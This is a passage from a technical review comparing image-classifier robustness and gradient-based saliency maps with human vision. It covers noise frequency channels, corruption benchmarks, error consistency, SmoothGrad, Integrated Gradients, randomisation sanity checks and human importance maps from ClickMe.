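| Noise level at 50% accuracy | Above 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A high score means that a little noise in the band is enough to do harm. They then numbered the bands from 0 to 6 and fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

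$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the band number, $A$ the height of the curve, $\mu$ its centre and $\sigma$ its spread. The centre frequency is $1.75\times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image, and the width at half height is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves.

The curve for the averaged human data, called the human channel, was centred on 39.6 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide, or about 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier experiments had found channels of similar width for recognising letters and detecting stripes, and the researchers call the one-octave channel "a canonical feature of human object recognition". The networks' curves were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, and noise that was too coarse or too fine to hinder people still caused the networks to fail.

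The exact width of the human curve is uncertain. The fitted values ($A = 4$, $\mu = 4.5$, $\sigma = 0.42$) imply a score of 2 in the bands centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 in the other five. The curve therefore depends on two bands, and its peak lies between them, where the researchers ran no test. A curve 1.3 octaves wide would pass within a tenth of a point of the same scores. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

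The range of noise levels also makes the human curve look narrower. The strongest noise was only twice the level at which people failed in their two most sensitive bands, so the test couldn't detect sensitivity in a neighbouring band where people would have failed at, say, three times that level. Most networks failed at about 0.02 to 0.04 in their most sensitive bands, so the test could detect a wider range of weaker sensitivities in the bands on either side. The difference between people and networks is probably real, since one standard deviation above the human average is 1.97 octaves, still less than the narrowest network's 2.30. But the researchers' summary that networks' channels are two to four times as wide as the human one is less certain.

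The channel's position in cycles per degree is also uncertain. If a participant's picture spanned 3.7 degrees, the channel's centre would be at about 11 cycles per degree, well above the peak of the contrast sensitivity function. If the picture spanned 10 degrees, the centre would be at 4 cycles per degree, close to the peak. Participants used their own screens and probably sat at different distances, so the experiment can't show whether the noise that hinders people most is also the noise they see best.

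### Channel width and adversarial training

Subramanian and colleagues isolated the effect of adversarial training by comparing versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the size of the adversarial changes used in training. Training with larger changes made the network more accurate under attack and widened its channel, moving it further from the human channel. Across these versions, the width, centre and height of the curve explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because the analysis used three predictors and at most ten networks.

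Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels were more accurate under attack. Among adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels were more accurate when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, but this correlation disappeared at the more usual limit of 4/255 (about 0.016). The researchers suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. However, their own adversarially trained networks became more robust even though their channels widened, so a network doesn't need a human-like channel width to be adversarially robust.

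Some details of the network results are inconsistent. The main text reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the widest channel, but the supplement lists it among the networks too inaccurate on low-contrast pictures to test. The overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of individual networks.

All 76 networks date from 2023 or earlier, and most were trained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show how wide the channel is in newer models trained on billions of web images. The 2025 experiment with InternVL3 found that noise does more harm in some bands than in others, but it didn't compare the width of the affected range with the human channel. The human result doesn't mean people cope well with fog either, because fog also reduces the photograph's contrast.

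### Human accuracy across corruption strengths

Larger datasets cover more kinds of damage. The most widely used is the model-vs-human benchmark, which Chang Ortega and colleagues used to test how well their networks generalise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a newer dataset built from distortions that are rare even in huge web image collections.

| Dataset | People | Responses | Viewing time | Corruptions |
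|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-vs-human | 90 | 85,120 | 200 ms | 17 sets, including contrast loss, low-pass and high-pass filtering, phase noise and uniform noise |
| Shen and colleagues | 7,718 | About 120,000, of which 70,000 on corrupted pictures | 200 ms | 14 types, including noise, blur, brightness and frost |
| Li and colleagues | 19 | 11,400 | 2.5 s | Six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and stickers, at five strengths |

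None of these datasets includes fog, and contrast loss reproduces only part of its effect.

Shen and colleagues covered the full range of corruption strengths more evenly than ImageNet-C does. They measured damage with Visual Information Fidelity, a computed estimate of how much of an image's visual information remains. By this measure, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers only 44% of the range and almost none of the milder half. Human accuracy curves for four types of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five types of blur, so human data on one type of noise can be used for another. But networks performed better on heavy uniform noise than on heavy Gaussian noise.

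In that 2024 study, none of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy across the full range of Gaussian noise, although the best three beat people at the heaviest levels. The gap was largest for blur. A year later, Li and colleagues found that, on their new distortions, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, however, people often outperformed the tested models under strong low-pass filtering.

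### Human–human baselines

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that a model and a person fail on the same pictures. A common measure of this is error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong, $p_o$, with how often that would happen by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a model and a person are each 80% accurate. By chance they would both be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 80% of pictures, $\kappa$ is 0.12 divided by 0.32, or about 0.38.

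Even people don't agree perfectly with each other. On the model-vs-human benchmark, where scores run to 1, Wolff and colleagues report average agreement of 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a large CLIP model, which was trained on captioned pictures. Blurring the model's input pictures raised its agreement with people to 0.37. Filtering them with the human contrast sensitivity function for 200-millisecond viewing worked about as well. A good part of the disagreement thus seems to come from fine detail that the model can use but people can't see in a brief flash.

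Blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average. This may have helped too, because two observers can reach a high $\kappa$ only if their accuracies are similar. Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model could in principle reach 0.67 on this benchmark, so the agreement between people is a point of comparison rather than a mathematical limit.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* argues that a model's agreement with people means little until one divides it by people's agreement with each other on the same pictures. If people agree only by chance, there is no shared human pattern for a model to match. It also proposes choosing corruptions by how hard they are for people, not by their nominal severity level. The difficulty score is

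$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's average accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, after a logit transformation that stretches the ends of the scale, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

The 2026 analysis applied this score to the model-vs-human data and sorted the conditions into four groups: close to normal, moderately hard, very hard, and so distorted that people could only guess. In 11 of the 65 distorted conditions, human accuracy was not reliably above chance. The proposal is to exclude the last group, because including it in an average mixes guesses with informative errors.

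Which models responded most like people depended on how hard the pictures were. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on moderately hard pictures, and less on very hard ones. Models trained on both pictures and text agreed well with people at both difficulty levels. But only four people saw each condition, so each human baseline comes from six pairs of people.

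Difficulty also matters when comparing low- and high-frequency corruptions. On moderately hard pictures, people made similar errors whatever the corruption, probably because they struggled with the same ambiguous photographs each time. Differences between corruptions were clearer on very hard pictures. An experiment with mild corruption might therefore find that people respond alike to low- and high-frequency corruptions only because neither removes much of the information they need.

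Even a high $\kappa$ doesn't show whether observers give the same wrong answers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared about 83,000 human responses under 12 kinds of distortion with those of several networks. It looked for asymmetric confusions, such as calling bears dogs more often than calling dogs bears. People showed slight asymmetries in 71% of category pairs. Networks showed asymmetries in 54%, but these were more than three times as large, with many pictures assigned to a few categories. Cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. If a model gives a picture of a dog a 0.1 probability of being "dog", the loss is the same whether the rest goes to "bear" or to "oven".

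## Computing the loss gradient and turning it into a map

Comparing a classifier with people also requires the classifier's loss gradient. Software computes it in a fraction of a second, but turning it into a map involves several choices, some of which can exaggerate or hide differences between gradients.

### The procedure

For the dog photograph, the steps are:

1. Choose the label, normally the correct one, "dog".
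2. Switch off the random elements that the network uses only in training, and run the photograph through it to get a raw score for each class.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to every pixel value. Software does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back to the image. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 entries.
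5. Combine the three colour entries at each pixel into one number.
6. Keep the signs or drop them.
7. Scale the numbers and display them as shades or colours.

Most networks rescale pixel values before the first layer, which changes the size of the gradient, so the experimenter should differentiate with respect to the original values that people saw. Training software also often averages the loss over a batch of images, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size.

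### Why a less confident model has a larger gradient

The logarithm splits the cross-entropy loss into two terms:

$$L = \log\sum_i \exp(z_i) - z_y$$

A small rise in the score $z_c$ changes the first term in proportion to $p_c$, the predicted probability of class $c$. It changes the second term only if $c$ is the correct class. With a target $t_c$ of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other,

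$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

Each score depends in turn on the pixels, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,\nabla_x z_c$$

The loss gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of all the raw class scores. The weight for each class is the model's error on that class.

If the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and $p$ is the probability of "dog", the formula becomes

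$$\nabla_x L = (1-p)\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{dog}})$$

The bracket determines the pattern, which shows the pixel changes that favour "cat" over "dog". The multiplier $1-p$ determines the size. It is 0.01 when the model is 99% confident in "dog" and 0.4 at 60% confidence. A corruption that only lowers confidence from 99% to 60% makes every entry 40 times larger and leaves the pattern unchanged.

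Real fog will usually change the bracket too, because the raw-score gradients depend on the image. With more than two classes, the pattern can change even if those gradients stay fixed:

$$\nabla_x L = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{c\neq y} q_c\,\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y\Big), \qquad q_c = \frac{p_c}{1-p_y}$$

Here $q_c$ is class $c$'s share of the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. If fog shifts that share from "wolf" to "sheep", the gradient will be large at different pixels.

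Some questions concern the gradient's pattern, such as whether it falls on the parts of the dog that people use or which spatial frequencies it contains. For these, the experimenter should first rescale every gradient to the same total energy. Otherwise, the images on which the model is least confident will dominate any average. Power is the square of amplitude, so in an averaged power spectrum one image at 60% confidence would count as much as 1,600 similar images at 99%.

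Gradient magnitudes matter for measuring how much a further small change would raise the loss, for example when testing whether a model is more fragile in fog than in clear weather. A study that compares magnitudes should also report the model's confidence, or divide each gradient by $1-p_y$, to show how much of the difference comes from confidence alone.

### Which label, which output, which image

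A comparison with human recognition should compute the loss for the correct label, since experimenters score people's answers against it. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2024) instead used the model's most probable class, because in practice nobody knows the correct label. The two choices agree whenever the model is right. When it is wrong and there are only two classes, they give gradients that point in opposite directions. Suppose the model gives a noisy picture of a dog a 40% probability of "dog" and 60% of "cat". The gradient for "dog" has a multiplier of 0.6, and the gradient for "cat" has a multiplier of 0.4 and the opposite sign. Since the gradients differ only in sign and scale, maps that drop the sign and rescale the values would look identical.

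In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) suggest using only images that the model classifies correctly, to separate prediction errors from explanation errors. In a study of corruptions, this would discard the images that the corruption harmed most.

Many saliency methods differentiate the raw score of one class instead of the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that two networks can then have very different maps even if they give identical probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's score adds $\nabla_x g$ to every raw-score gradient, but it doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss and its gradient stay the same.

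A raw score also doesn't account for competition between classes. If brightening the lawn raises the scores for "dog" and "wolf" equally, the raw-score map for "dog" highlights the lawn. The two effects cancel in the loss gradient if "wolf" is the only serious rival. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's internal layers. Grad-CAM's map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's raw-score map and those of the other classes.

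One can also differentiate the probability of the correct class. Lerma and Lucas's formulas imply that this gradient equals $-p_y\nabla_x L$, so it has the same pattern as the loss gradient with the signs reversed, but its size differs. With two classes, its multiplier is $p(1-p)$, which is small when the model is confidently right or confidently wrong. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 1%, this multiplier is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the loss gradient.

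Tests of saliency methods don't settle which model output is best to differentiate. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradients of raw scores located the relevant region better than gradients of probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) discusses results that favour probabilities, but notes that the tests measured changes in probability, which made the outcome fairly predictable. To find which image changes raise the loss, the experimenter needs the gradient of the loss, even if another map locates objects better.

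The experimenter must also decide whether to take the gradient at the clean photograph or the foggy one. The clean gradient shows which small changes to the original would increase the loss, while the foggy gradient shows which further changes would increase it. The clean gradient is the one to use for predicting which corruptions will hurt the model's performance. Comparing the two can show whether fog changes which pixels matter.

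The gradients for a clean photograph and a foggy one may differ for reasons that have little to do with fog. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. A careful study would therefore compute gradients for several imperceptibly altered copies of the clean photograph and attribute a difference to fog only if it exceeds the variation among those copies.

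### From numbers to a picture

The right way to combine a pixel's red, green and blue gradient entries depends on the corruption. Haze brightens all three colours about equally, so its effect on the loss depends on the sum of the signed entries. If they are +2, −1 and −1, the sum is zero and haze on that pixel does not change the loss, to a first approximation. Simonyan and colleagues' rule of keeping the largest absolute value would assign the pixel a value of 2. That rule suits a map of sensitivity to any colour change, but it does not predict the effect of haze.

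On ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by dropping the gradient's sign. They suggest that the sign depends on context. For example, brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background, but may lower it if the ball is dark on a white one. Computing a gradient spectrum, however, requires the signs, as the earlier example of haze and ripple shows.

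A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If these gradients set the top of the brightness scale, the map is almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. This is fine for a picture, but measurements should use the uncapped gradient, since capping lowers the values of the pixels to which the loss is most sensitive.

Scaling each map to its own maximum makes its pattern visible but hides differences in magnitude. In the two-class example, the maps at 99% and 60% confidence would look the same. If they shared one scale with 256 shades of grey, the brightest pixel of the 99% map would have a value of about 6, which is practically black. A figure therefore needs a common scale to compare magnitudes and separate scales to compare patterns.

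Some methods multiply the map by the photograph, which makes the map look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that this sharpness may come from the photograph itself, and that pixels with a value of zero, usually black ones, can never show up. This is a serious flaw when comparing the map with human perception, because edges that people notice in the photograph would appear in the map even if the network were insensitive to them.

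### What SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average

Raw gradient maps tend to look grainy. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds fresh random noise to the photograph $n$ times, computes a map $M$ for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Judging by eye, they preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

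If SmoothGrad keeps the signs of the maps it averages, the result estimates the gradient of the model's average output over noisy copies of the image. The recommended noise is as strong as the milder settings of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise. A SmoothGrad map of a clean dog photograph therefore describes how the model responds to changes in visibly noisy copies of it.

Smilkov and colleagues averaged gradients of a raw class score. Averaging loss gradients instead gives more weight to the copies on which the model is least sure. If the model is 99% confident on 49 copies and 60% confident on one, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.4, so that single copy contributes almost as much as the other 49 together.

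Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses a different problem. A pixel may have mattered a lot to the output even though the output no longer responds to small changes in it. Their example is a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$, and multiplies the average by the difference between them:

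$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the entries add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image.

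| Map | Images at which it takes gradients | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss gradient | The photograph | Which small change would raise the loss fastest? |
| SmoothGrad of the loss | Noisy copies | Which small change would raise the average loss over noisy copies fastest? |
| Integrated Gradients | A line of images from the baseline to the photograph | How much did each pixel contribute to the difference in output from the baseline? |

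The map from Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. With the usual black baseline, black pixels always get zero, so the map could miss a black dog. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which black, white, noisy and blurred baselines highlighted entirely different regions of the same image. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

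The path between the two images also affects the map. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduced the photograph's main structures before its fine details and got cleaner maps than with a straight-line path. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't guarantee a more faithful account of the model.

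For corruptions, a more natural baseline $x'$ is the clean photograph. If $x$ is the foggy photograph and $F$ is the loss, the entries add up to the rise in loss that the fog caused. The images along the line from $x'$ to $x$ look like the same scene in thinner fog. This method can divide the rise in loss among the pixels even when the corruption is strong, whereas the gradient at the clean photograph can do so only when the corruption is small.

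### How averaging affects frequencies

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour's 2024 paper, which they posted online in 2025, contains a proof that differentiation amplifies high frequencies while averaging over perturbed inputs suppresses them. A simple case shows why. Suppose the model's output varies as $\sin(kx)$ when one pixel's brightness $x$ changes. Its derivative is $k\cos(kx)$, so the faster the output varies, the larger the gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the derivative by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is close to zero for large $k$. The combined factor is

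$$k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

With noise, the factor peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$, so the noise level determines which variations the map emphasises. Noise can also reverse the ranking of two pixels. If $k$ is 5 for one pixel and 20 for another, their factors are 5 and 20 without noise, but about 3 and 0.007 with $\sigma = 0.2$. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that such reversals can occur, and that the signs in an Integrated Gradients map can change with how far along the line one averages. They recommend squaring gradients before averaging, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. However, the squared values can't be used for a gradient spectrum, which depends on the signs.

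"Frequency" in this proof means how fast the output varies as a pixel gets brighter. It does not mean spatial frequency, so the proof doesn't show that SmoothGrad removes fine spatial detail from a map. In a follow-up, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the two are linked in photographs, where neighbouring pixels have similar values. Networks whose output changes sharply should then have grainier gradients. Their theorem rests on a simplified theory of neural networks, so their measurements are the better evidence. They converted each map's values to ranks and computed its average spatial frequency, in arbitrary units, over 1,000 images:

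| Network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.396 |
| Same design with a smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, lowered the mean frequency by 27% in the plain network, 6% in ResNet-50 and less than 1% in the transformer. Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but it barely changed the frequency in any of them. Smoothing may therefore change a map's spectrum a lot or very little, depending on the network and the method.

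Smoothing the ReLU and retraining almost halved the frequency of the raw gradient without any averaging. Smilkov and colleagues left open in 2017 whether the grain in gradient maps reflects something real about the network, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls this uncertain. The retraining result suggests that much of the grain comes from the function the network computes, and Yavari and colleagues mention pooling and striding layers as another source. Whatever its origin, the grain is part of the exact derivative of the loss, so a comparison with human sensitivity should start from the raw gradient and report smoothed versions separately.

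### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use maps of this kind. Adapted to loss gradients and corrupted images, the essentials are:

- the model, its training, and any rescaling of the pixel values
- the label, and whether the study differentiated the loss, a raw score or a probability
- whether it took the gradient at the clean or the corrupted image, and the model's confidence there
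- how it combined the colour channels, and whether it kept the signs
- any capping, smoothing or multiplication by the image, and whether maps share a scale
- for SmoothGrad, the noise level, number of copies and random seed; for Integrated Gradients, the baseline, path and number of steps
- whether the map changes when the experimenter randomises the network's weights

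## Comparing gradient maps with what people see and use in an image

The quickest way to compare a gradient map with human vision is to look at it, and much of the evidence for perceptually aligned gradients consists of pictures for readers to inspect. A more demanding method is to ask people which parts of an object they use to recognize it, then calculate how well the map agrees with their answers. Almost all studies of both kinds used clean photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence about corruptions such as fog and noise.

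### Judging maps by eye

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs from a few broad ImageNet groups such as "dog" and "bird". The standard networks' gradients looked like random noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the object's edges. The researchers didn't smooth the maps. For the photographs, they only capped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the result, so the difference comes from the networks, not the processing.

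Following an adversarially trained network's gradient for many steps often made a picture look like a member of another class. The changes allowed were much larger than those in training.

A year later, Kaur and colleagues got similar pictures without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by averaging a network's output over many noisy copies of the picture:

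$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range from black to white. When the researchers changed photographs step by step towards a target class, the photographs came to resemble that class, as they do with adversarial training. One coherent object tended to appear with heavier noise, while lighter noise produced fragments of the object all over the picture. The total change was large, about 0.10 per colour value on a picture 224 pixels square, which is slightly stronger than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

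Kaur and colleagues took this as support for the idea that all robust classifiers have such gradients. But a smoothed classifier's gradient is the average of the network's gradients over noisy copies of the image, which is what SmoothGrad computes, so averaging may partly explain why the gradients look cleaner. They also raised the raw class score instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss, because the resulting pictures were more convincing. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence about the loss gradient.

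Figures like these can show that two networks have very different gradients and that a gradient need not look like noise. They are not enough to establish that the pattern shows what people use to recognise the object, because readers already know what the photograph shows and which network produced each map. Neither study tested viewers without this information.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured how clean maps look with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal values and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the total. A map can score high on this index and still highlight the wrong pixels. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68. On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, where the adversarial changes in training were much smaller, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

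Viewers may also learn less from a saliency map than they think. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) summarises user tests in which the maps helped people spot a model's biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

### Why edges are misleading

A map that traces edges will look sensible on almost any photograph of an object, whatever the network has learned. In a photograph of a dog, for example, the outline, eyes and muzzle all show up as edges. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) visually compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though the edge detector involves no network or training.

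Even an untrained network can produce edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed why with a network that has a single layer. It slides a filter $w$ of 3 by 3 numbers over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a$ be 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q} w_{pq}\;a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

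where $p$ and $q$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1.

On an evenly lit patch of wall, $a$ is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Where the wall meets a dark door, $a$ is 1 at some of the nine positions and 0 at others, so the gradient changes and a line appears on the map. This happens with almost any filter, including a random one. The researchers suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

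The remedy is to measure how closely a map matches the output of an edge detector. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of a picture and are not loss gradients. It found a large difference between two current models. The average correlation between attention and edge strength was 0.45 in one task and 0.38 in another for Molmo, but 0.03 and 0.06 for Qwen3.5.

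The same study found that three hand-designed formulas for visual saliency predicted people's brain responses in early visual cortex well. So some agreement with human data is possible without any knowledge of objects.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, the experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares each new map with the original. In the second, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't do better than guessing on new pictures, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps don't show what that network learned about objects.

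| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivative of a class score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from an internal layer | Passed |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the two methods above | Failed |
| Gradient times image, Integrated Gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values | Mixed |

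The result was mixed because it depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map's values. For a photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The map's absolute values also still correlated with the original ones, while the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Multiplying the gradient by the image had kept the bird visible even when the gradient itself contributed little to the outline.

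Later work has weakened the case for using these tests to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the test pictures mostly contain one centred object, so the maps of a random network and a trained one may both be right to highlight it. They built a task that pasted together pictures of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both objects, so both methods passed on this task.

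Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that noisy maps pass too easily. A common measure of similarity between maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so the score is low whatever happened to the network. The gradients of standard networks look much like noise, which would help them pass.

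Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, lower layers that did not respond to grass and water before randomisation still did not respond to them afterwards. In a ResNet-34, whose skip connections let signals bypass a layer, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

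Binder and colleagues also tested how well each map predicted the effect of blurring parts of the picture, and Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient. But blurring a whole region is a large change, so this result isn't a reason to drop the gradient in a study of small changes.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example on a new transformer classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). For a loss gradient, the test is mainly useful for checking how the gradient was processed into a map. The exact derivative depends on the network by definition, but smoothing it, taking absolute values or multiplying it by the image can hide that dependence behind the image's own edges. Even a map that depends entirely on the network may not resemble anything people use.

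### Human importance maps

The largest source of human data for testing that resemblance is ClickMe, an online game that covers 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Fel and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare people with 84 networks. A player selects parts of a photograph, which appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as early as possible. Averaging over players gives each pixel a probability of selection.

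In ClickMe, the player's partner is a neural network, so players may learn to select the parts of an image that help that network. Clicktionary, a smaller game, pairs two people and covers 200 images. Fel and colleagues used data from both games.

For each picture, they ranked the pixels by importance in the human map and in the network's gradient map, then correlated the two rankings. Rank correlation ignores the maps' scale, so the network's confidence doesn't affect the score through the size of the gradient. To estimate how high a score could reasonably be, they split the players into two random groups 1,000 times and correlated the groups' average maps. The mean correlation was 0.66, and they divided every network's score by it. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25 before the division.

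Even that score may partly reflect how people take photographs. They tend to put objects near the centre, so a map that is bright in the middle will agree somewhat with the human map of almost any picture. As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average ClickMe map as the prediction for every image, and only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this control did.

Beyond a certain accuracy, better classifiers agreed less with people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored 22% on agreement with people, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The trade-off also appeared with the Clicktionary maps, so the network partner in ClickMe is unlikely to be the cause. Fel and colleagues suggest that accurate networks may rely on shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often appear with certain labels.

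Marking the same regions as people is also different from using them in the same way. In a further experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels on a phase-scrambled background. Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 was the most similar to people in how its accuracy rose as more pixels were shown, despite its low score on the maps.

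The researchers then trained networks to match the human maps directly, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\sum_i \big\|\,z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+\big\|$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $h$ is the human map. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to several sizes, so they have to agree in both outline and detail. The function $z$ puts them on a common scale, and the plus sign keeps only values above the map's average. A further term, omitted here, penalises large weights.

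With this training, a vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. Three other networks also became better aligned without losing accuracy, so a trade-off between the two is not inevitable. The high alignment score is less surprising because the training maps came from the same game used to measure alignment. The timed experiment is a more independent check because the harmonised transformer was not trained for that task, and it still behaved more like people.

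Newer models have mostly followed the same trend. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the comparison using smoothed gradients from hundreds of networks. Alignment was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose maps captured about half the variance in the human maps. It fell steeply among more accurate networks, and neither the amount of training data nor the training method explained which of these agreed better with people. Some of them relied on background textures and even watermarks.

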